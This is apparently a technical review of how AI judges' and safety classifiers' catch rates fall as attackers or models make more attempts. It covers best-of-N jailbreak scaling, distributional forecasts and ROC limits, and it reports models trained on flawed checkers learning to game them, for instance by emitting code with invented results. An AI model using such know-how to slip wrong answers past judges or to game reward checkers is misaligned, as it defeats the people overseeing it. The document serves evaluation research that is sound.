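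In the two pairings without a significant gain, the critics were no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges mostly stopped checking solutions themselves. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own verification in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31% of cases and mostly summarized the critique. Testing only this judge would have suggested that critiques are useless, while testing only Claude would have suggested that they help. With only five pairings, however, the researchers cannot separate the effects of these two conditions from those of general differences in capability.

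Nobody selected the solutions to fool the judge, so all of these gains describe N = 1. The same gain at N = 1 could lead to very different curves. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers without a critique and 20% with one. If the critique lowers the acceptance rate from 30% to 20% on every question, the chance that the judge rejects all of ten wrong drafts rises from 3% to 11%. If the critique makes the judge impossible to fool on a third of the questions and changes nothing on the others, that chance rises to 35%. Researchers could tell these cases apart by collecting several wrong drafts per question and recording how many pass on each.

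### Separating solving from explaining

A format can also change how many answers are wrong, so a judge can catch a larger share of the wrong answers in one format and still miss more of them. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and each wrong answer that reaches the judge is the most convincing of ten drafts. In format A, the model gets 800 right, and the judge misses about 37 of the 200 wrong answers. Format B is harder to write, so the model gets only 600 right, and the judge misses 40 of the 400 wrong answers.

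Requiring formal proofs can greatly reduce the number of problems a model solves. In mid-2025, *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) reported that the best formal prover it considered solved less than 19% of a set of university competition problems, while the best model writing ordinary proofs solved almost 83% of the subset tested. A newer private system had already reached 50% with formal proofs, so a gap measured for one generation of models may not apply to the next.

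The two kinds of proof also make it harder to agree on what counts as wrong. *The Open Proof Corpus* found that only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof, even though its final answers were about as accurate as those of the other leading models. A judge that rejects a correct answer because its proof is flawed makes a mistake on a test of final answers, but not on a test of proofs.

In Kim and Lee's method, a second model rewrites each solution for the judge. The rewriter preserved the answer 99.8% of the time. Researchers could use this method to put one set of answers into several formats, so that differences between the curves could not come from the solver making different mistakes.

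When the solver was wrong, which was about 43% of the time, the rewriter had to present a wrong answer in a form meant to be convincing. Kim and Lee acknowledge that in these cases the faithful rewriter has the same role as the sneaky one. Their results don't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two jobs, because the rewriter started from a finished solution while the model that did both jobs could not reason first. Kim and Lee suggest giving that model time to reason, which would make the comparison fairer.

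### When one figure is enough

A single figure is enough when the developer knows that little effort goes into the wrong answers. Suppose a company uses a judge only to catch a model's accidental mistakes. The company shows users the model's first answer and has never trained the model on this judge's verdicts, and nobody gains from getting a mistake past the judge. The company can then compare the formats at N = 1, where format A lets through 2% of wrong answers and format B lets through 5%, and ignore the catch rates at N = 100.

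Testing at one level also gives more precise results when researchers can collect only a limited number of verdicts. If people judge 500 wrong answers in each format, all on different questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points, small enough to detect the three-point gap. If the researchers spread the same number of verdicts over five levels of pressure, the standard error at N = 1 grows to 2.6 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

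The company does have to be fairly sure that nearly everyone puts in little effort. Suppose most wrong answers come from people who write one draft and the rest from people who try 100. Format A catches more wrong answers overall only if the second group produces less than about 4% of them.

Training also adds optimization pressure, even if users ask for only one answer. Zhu and colleagues followed an open model, Tulu 3.1, through its training on grade-school mathematics problems. Of the wrong answers that judges had accepted without seeing an explanation, judges caught 72% with the explanation before preference training and 60% after it, even though the judges were not used in the training. A developer who wants to rely on one figure should therefore measure it on the finished model and again after any further training.

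## What can be predicted beyond the effort that was tested

Developers often can't test a judge at the level of optimization pressure it will face in use, so several research groups have tried to predict results at high pressure from results at low pressure. Most of their data come from attacks on models' safeguards, where an attempt succeeds if a classifier flags the model's response as harmful. The same formulas apply to judges, because the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds corresponds to one minus the catch rate after N drafts.

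### Power laws

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, made up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests and fitted this formula to the results:

−log(success rate) = *a* × N^(−*b*)

For one model, the success rate was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. A curve through those two points has *b* ≈ 0.28, so each tenfold increase in N roughly halves the negative log of the success rate. If the curve continued to hold, the success rate would be about 88% after 100,000 attempts.

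To test the formula, the researchers fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to forecast the success rate at 7,200 or 10,000 attempts. The average error was 4.6 percentage points, but the forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates. For a defender, a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high.

The power-law fit is surprising because the catch rate on any single question is (1 − *p*)^N, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average over questions follows a power law with exponent *b* only if the density of *p* near zero is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1). The average falls this slowly only when there are enough very hard questions, in the right proportions. One model in the 2024 data did not follow a power law because attacks had succeeded on every request within the budget, so no very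 hard requests were left. A power-law forecast is therefore a guess about questions on which *p* is too small to measure.

### The Beta distribution

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, make that guess explicit. They assume that *p* follows a Beta distribution across questions, with a density proportional to *p*^(α − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(β − 1). Averaging (1 − *p*)^N over this density gives the same kind of integral with β + N in place of β, so

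catch rate after N drafts = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) ≈ (Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)) × N^(−α)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and B(*x*, *y*) = Γ(*x*)Γ(*y*)/Γ(*x* + *y*). The power law appears because, after N drafts, the questions on which no draft has fooled the judge are mostly those where *p* is below about 1/N. Under a Beta distribution, the share of such questions is roughly proportional to N^(−α).

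With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the catch rate is 91% at N = 1, 59% at N = 10, 26% at N = 100 and 11% at N = 1,000. At large N, each tenfold increase in N multiplies the catch rate by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4. A larger α makes the catch rate fall faster, although this relationship is reversed by mistake in one sentence of the paper.

Feng and colleagues fitted the distribution to 100 attempts per request and forecast the success rate at 1,000. Over 12 combinations of attack, model and classifier, the average error was 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true *p*, was off by 12 points. It assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never have one.

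Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why fitting a straight line to the logarithms, as in the 2024 work, can go wrong. The points all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated. A power law also describes only the later part of the curve, and a small test may fit the line to an earlier part with a different slope. In their comparisons, this method sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. Fitting a Beta distribution to the counts of successes worked much better, especially when they made most of the attempts on the questions with the fewest successes. But they point out that even unlimited attempts would not guarantee a correct forecast, because the questions' true success rates may not follow a Beta distribution.

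### An exponent that drifts

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the catch rate does not follow a power law with a fixed exponent. In tests on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the exponent rose from 0.1 at N = 2 to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Biroli explains this with a model in which *p* is approximately log-normal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely hard questions than any power law, so the catch rate falls increasingly steeply on a logarithmic plot.

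Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan reported earlier that the power law eventually gives way to an exponential decline. Biroli attributes this change to the limited number of requests in a test. Once attacks have succeeded on all the others, only the hardest request is left, and the catch rate on a single request falls exponentially. If this is right, the change reflects the size of the test more than the model. In the Beta example above, the change would typically happen after about 1,600 drafts in a test with ten questions, and after more than a million in a test with 159.

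Biroli doubts power laws but still used a model fitted to 100 variants of each request to predict the results for 10,000. The forecast catch rate was off by a factor of about 1.2 on average, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta fit on the two models tested. A forecast fitted to half of the requests also worked on the other half.

These forecasts extrapolate less far than the step from 100 to 10,000 suggests. Biroli drew 300 responses to each of the 100 variants, so the fit used 30,000 responses per request, three times as many as the run it predicted. The result supports the log-normal shape but doesn't show that 100 responses would have been enough.

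### The two ends of the ROC curve

In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) study how often the answer selected with a judge's help is correct. They prove that accuracy at low sampling effort does not determine accuracy at high effort.

Their proof uses the ROC curve, a standard way to describe a judge that gives scores. Suppose the judge accepts every answer that scores above some threshold. Let *T* be the share of correct answers it accepts and *F* the share of wrong answers it accepts. The ROC curve plots *T* against *F* for every possible threshold. Lowering the threshold moves along the curve from the bottom left corner, where only the highest-scoring answers pass, to the top right corner, where every answer passes.

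Now suppose a developer draws answers until one passes, and a share π of the model's answers are correct. Then

accuracy = π*T* / (π*T* + (1 − π)*F*)

average number of draws = 1 / (π*T* + (1 − π)*F*)

At low effort the threshold is low, so how accuracy first improves depends on the top right corner of the curve, which shows whether the lowest-scoring answers are wrong. At high effort the threshold is high, so accuracy depends on the bottom left corner, which shows whether the highest-scoring answers are correct. If the curve leaves that corner with slope *s*, accuracy approaches *s*π/(*s*π + 1 − π) as effort increases. With π = 0.5, a slope of 9 gives 90% and a slope of 0.25 gives 20%. A judge that catches obviously wrong answers may still miss convincing ones, so the shape of one corner is a poor guide to the shape of the other.

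Best-of-N approaches the same limit. Suppose two judges rank a model's answers almost identically. For both judges, 20% of the answers in the lower-scoring half are correct, and 80% of those between the median and the top 1% are correct. The answers in the top 1% are all correct for the first judge and all wrong for the second.

| Share of selected answers that are correct | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
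|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% correct | 50% | 65% | 82% | 93% | Over 99.9% |
| Top 1% wrong | 49% | 63% | 72% | 29% | 0.003% |

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that if two judges differ only in the top fraction δ of their rankings, their best-of-N accuracies differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N. A difference confined to the top 1% can change accuracy by at most two percentage points at N = 2, but by up to 63 at N = 100.

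Dorner and colleagues prove a stronger result for a single question with independent draws, a frozen judge and answers that are either right or wrong. For any tested range of N and any level of measurement precision, every judge except one whose accuracy already approaches 100% has two counterparts that look the same over that range. The accuracy of one eventually falls to zero, while the accuracy of the other rises to 100%.

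It also allows the ROC curve to have any shape. If a higher score always means that an answer is at least as likely to be correct, more sampling never hurts, which rules out the fall to zero. The rise to 100% is still possible, so early results can't show how good the judge will become.

The theorem shows what is possible but not how often it happens. In the researchers' experiments, several judges looked almost identical on one mathematics question up to N = 3 and then diverged. On a whole set of grade-school problems, a 4-billion-parameter judge matched a 32-billion-parameter one at low effort but not at high effort. Gui and colleagues found that failures among the top-scoring answers were rare in public data on several tasks, and that all of them involved code. But in one of their simulations, quality rose up to N = 512 even though their theory guarantees that it eventually returns to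 the level of random selection. They advise against ever extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of answers in the pool.

### Why some forecasts work anyway

These results are compatible. A forecast works if its assumption about the hardest questions is true, and the early part of a curve isn't enough to tell whether it is. In the Beta example, 12% of questions have a *p* below 0.001. The table shows what happens if those questions are different. It also includes a log-normal distribution that gives nearly the same catch rates as the Beta at N = 10 and N = 100.

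| How *p* varies across questions | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, with α = 0.4 and β = 4 | 59% | 26% | 11% | 4% |
| The same, but *p* = 0 on the hardest 12% | 59% | 27% | 13% | 12% |
| The same, but *p* = 0.001 on the hardest 12% | 59% | 26% | 6% | Under 0.001% |
| Log-normal | 59% | 26% | 6% | 0.7% |

A test with 159 questions and 100 drafts on each could hardly distinguish the first three judges. The hardest 12% would be 19 questions, with 1,900 drafts in total. On average, about two of those drafts would pass if *p* were 0.001, and none if *p* were zero. The log-normal judge would be easier to recognize, because its catch rate at N = 1 is 84% instead of 91%.

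Feng et al. and Biroli could check their forecasts because they also ran the longer tests. Their success is good evidence that the assumptions held for those requests and attacks, over the range they checked. A developer who hasn't run the longer test on a new judge has to assume that the new questions resemble the old ones.

Some limits hold without any assumption about the distribution. If drafts are independent and the judge is frozen, the catch rate can't rise as N grows, so a judge that catches 26% after 100 drafts will catch 26% or less after 1,000. The relative rate of decline also can't increase, because the judge tends to fail first on the questions where it is weakest. In the Beta example, the 100th draft lowers the catch rate by about 0.4% of its current value. Another 900 drafts at that pace would leave 0.8%, so the catch rate at N = 1,000 must lie between 0.8% and 26%, which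 is a wide range. By N = 10,000 the lower limit is practically zero.

### When no attack succeeds

A test in which every attack fails gives no curve to extrapolate. If none of *n* independent drafts on a question passes, the 95% upper bound on *p* is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 drafts, the bound is about 1%. If *p* were that high, an attacker with 3,000 drafts would be practically certain to succeed, since the chance that the judge rejects them all would be 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with N drafts has at most a 5% chance of success, the researcher needs about 58 × N drafts with no successes, or about 175,000 for an attacker with 3,000 drafts.

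How the 300 drafts are spread across questions also matters. With 30 drafts on each of ten questions, *p* could be as high as 9.5% on any one of them. If each draft answers a different question, the bound applies only to the average *p*, and the catch rate after 3,000 drafts per question could be anything from zero to 100%.

Assuming a distribution for *p* narrows the range of predictions a lot. If *p* follows the Beta distribution in the example, a judge that has rejected 300 drafts on a question has a 38% chance of rejecting all of the next 3,000. But that estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption, since the 300 rejections alone are consistent with the judge almost certainly accepting at least one of the next 3,000.

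*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gets more information from failed attacks by measuring how close each one came to succeeding. For each of up to 1,000 queries, Jones, Tong and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would give a particular harmful response. They then used the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest one among 10,000 to 90,000 new queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Someone testing a judge could similarly record the judge's scores for rejected drafts, because a draft that almost passed is a warning sign that a pass/fail record would not show.

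This method forecasts the weakest point among many queries, while the Beta and log-normal fits depend on the hardest questions. The right choice for a developer depends on whether an attacker would accept success on any question or wants it on a particular one. Jones and colleagues assume future queries come from the same source as the test queries, and they did not study attackers who adapt.

### From sampling to training

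Some theory supports using best-of-N as a stand-in for training. Khalaf and colleagues cite proofs that best-of-N becomes equivalent to reinforcement learning with a limit on KL divergence. Dorner and colleagues prove a related result for judges that only accept or reject: as the penalty for moving away from the original model shrinks to zero, the ideal trained model gives the same answers as sampling from the original model until the judge accepts an answer. These results describe the optimum for each question separately. Real training proceeds in small steps, and what a model learns on one question changes its answers to others.

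Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, used the same flawed judges to select a model's answers and to train the model. The model had 1 billion parameters and solved grade-school mathematics problems. Each judge was an automatic answer checker that Hou weakened by either reversing a random share of its verdicts or making it check only the answer's format. For selection, the judge picked one of 32 answers. For training, it provided the reward for 80 steps, and an accurate checker then measured the result on new questions. The table shows what share of the improvement achieved with a perfect judge remained with each flawed judge. Where two figures appear, they come from two runs.

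| Judge | Selection | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 57% | 91%, 106% |
| 30% of verdicts reversed | 14% | 61%, 83% |
| Checks only the format | Almost none | 30%, 16% |

Random checker errors harm selection more than training because one wrong verdict can decide which answer is selected. If 20% of a model's answers to a question are correct and the checker reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, only 69% of the accepted answers are correct, and drawing more answers doesn't raise that share. Training averages over many verdicts. Random reversals shrink the difference in average reward between correct and wrong answers, but correct answers still get the higher average. This kind of training also rescales rewards within each group of answers, which largely cancels the shrinkage.

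The exact percentages are uncertain because the perfect judge had only one training run and Hou measured the training results for 30% reversals on a different set of questions. The gap at 10% is still large enough that a forecast for training based on best-of-32 would have been much too pessimistic.

A forecast from sampling can be much too optimistic with other kinds of error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which a model can't learn to cause, from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that random errors mainly slow training down, as long as the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, which is the same as its catch rate being above its false-alarm rate.

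*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of systematic checker errors on models learning to add decimal numbers. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models mostly kept doing correct arithmetic, but their accuracy levelled off early. When the word was "python", the models learned to write code followed by an invented result, and accuracy collapsed to almost zero. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. In another comparison, a checker with a lower error rate caused a collapse, while one with a higher error rate caused only a plateau.

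If the original model rarely triggers a flaw of this kind, an early catch rate or a short best-of-N curve won't reliably reveal it. Before using a sampling curve to predict the effect of training, a developer should read the wrong answers that the judge accepted and look for a shared feature. If the same phrase or style keeps appearing, the model can probably learn it, and training may lower the judge's accuracy far more than the curve suggests. Finding no shared feature is weaker evidence, because one may exist but be too rare to have appeared in the sample.

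### Stronger attackers, new attacks and other judges

Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values describe one combination of attacker, model, classifier and set of requests. In one of their tests, the attack with the lower success rate at N = 1 overtook the other at N = 15. A curve for a weak attacker therefore doesn't show how fast a stronger attacker's success rate will rise, even if we know how the two compare on a first attempt.

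A few samples from a stronger attacker help predict how well it will do, but sometimes only slightly. Jones and colleagues used small samples from two models to forecast which would find the worst query on a given budget. One model was better, but the other could generate more queries within the budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

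A new kind of attack can make the formulas invalid. The Beta and log-normal forecasts both require independent attempts, so they don't apply to attackers who learn from rejections. Suppose *p* starts at 0.001 and grows by 1% with every rejected draft. The judge then has an 84% chance of rejecting all of the first 100 drafts, compared with 90% if *p* had stayed the same, and few tests would detect the difference. Its chance of rejecting all of the first 500 is almost zero, but would be 61% under the formula with a constant *p*.

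Results for one judge also transfer poorly to another. In Biroli's experiments, one classifier flagged 4.4% of the responses as harmful and a second flagged 0.3% of them. When people checked a sample from one model, only 14% of the first classifier's flags were right, compared with 79% of the second's. For that model, the first classifier had flagged a response to even the hardest request after around 100 attempts, while the fitted model predicts that this would take about 20,000 with the second. The log-normal shape gave good forecasts with both classifiers, so a researcher might reuse it for a new judge, but would have to measure the parameters again.

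A curve measured with one kind of input to the judge is a poor basis for predicting where accuracy will peak with another, even when the judge is the same. Gui and colleagues had one reward model score the same pool of answers with and without the question. The accuracy of the selected answers peaked at N = 64 with the question. Without it, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen six percentage points by N = 256.

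### Claims a curve can and cannot justify

The claims below are ordered from best supported to least supported. The figures come from the Beta example, with a test that stops at 100 drafts per question.

| Claim | Support from the curve | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The judge catches about 26% of wrong answers after 100 of these drafts | Strong | Correct labels and enough questions |
| It will catch no more than 26% after 1,000 | Strong | The same judge, questions and attack |
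| It will catch at least 0.8% after 1,000 | Fairly strong | Independent drafts and a precisely measured slope |
| It will catch about 11% after 1,000 | Moderate | A distribution that has predicted longer runs on similar questions |
| It will catch about 4% after 10,000 | Weak | The same distribution holding for questions too hard to measure |
| Best-of-N accuracy will keep rising beyond the tested N | Weak | Whether the very highest-scoring answers are correct |
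| The judge will hold up equally well in training | Very weak | Whether its errors follow a pattern that a model can learn |
| It will hold up equally well against a stronger attacker or a new kind of attack | None | New tests with that attacker or attack |
| Another judge will have the same catch rate | None | New tests of that judge |
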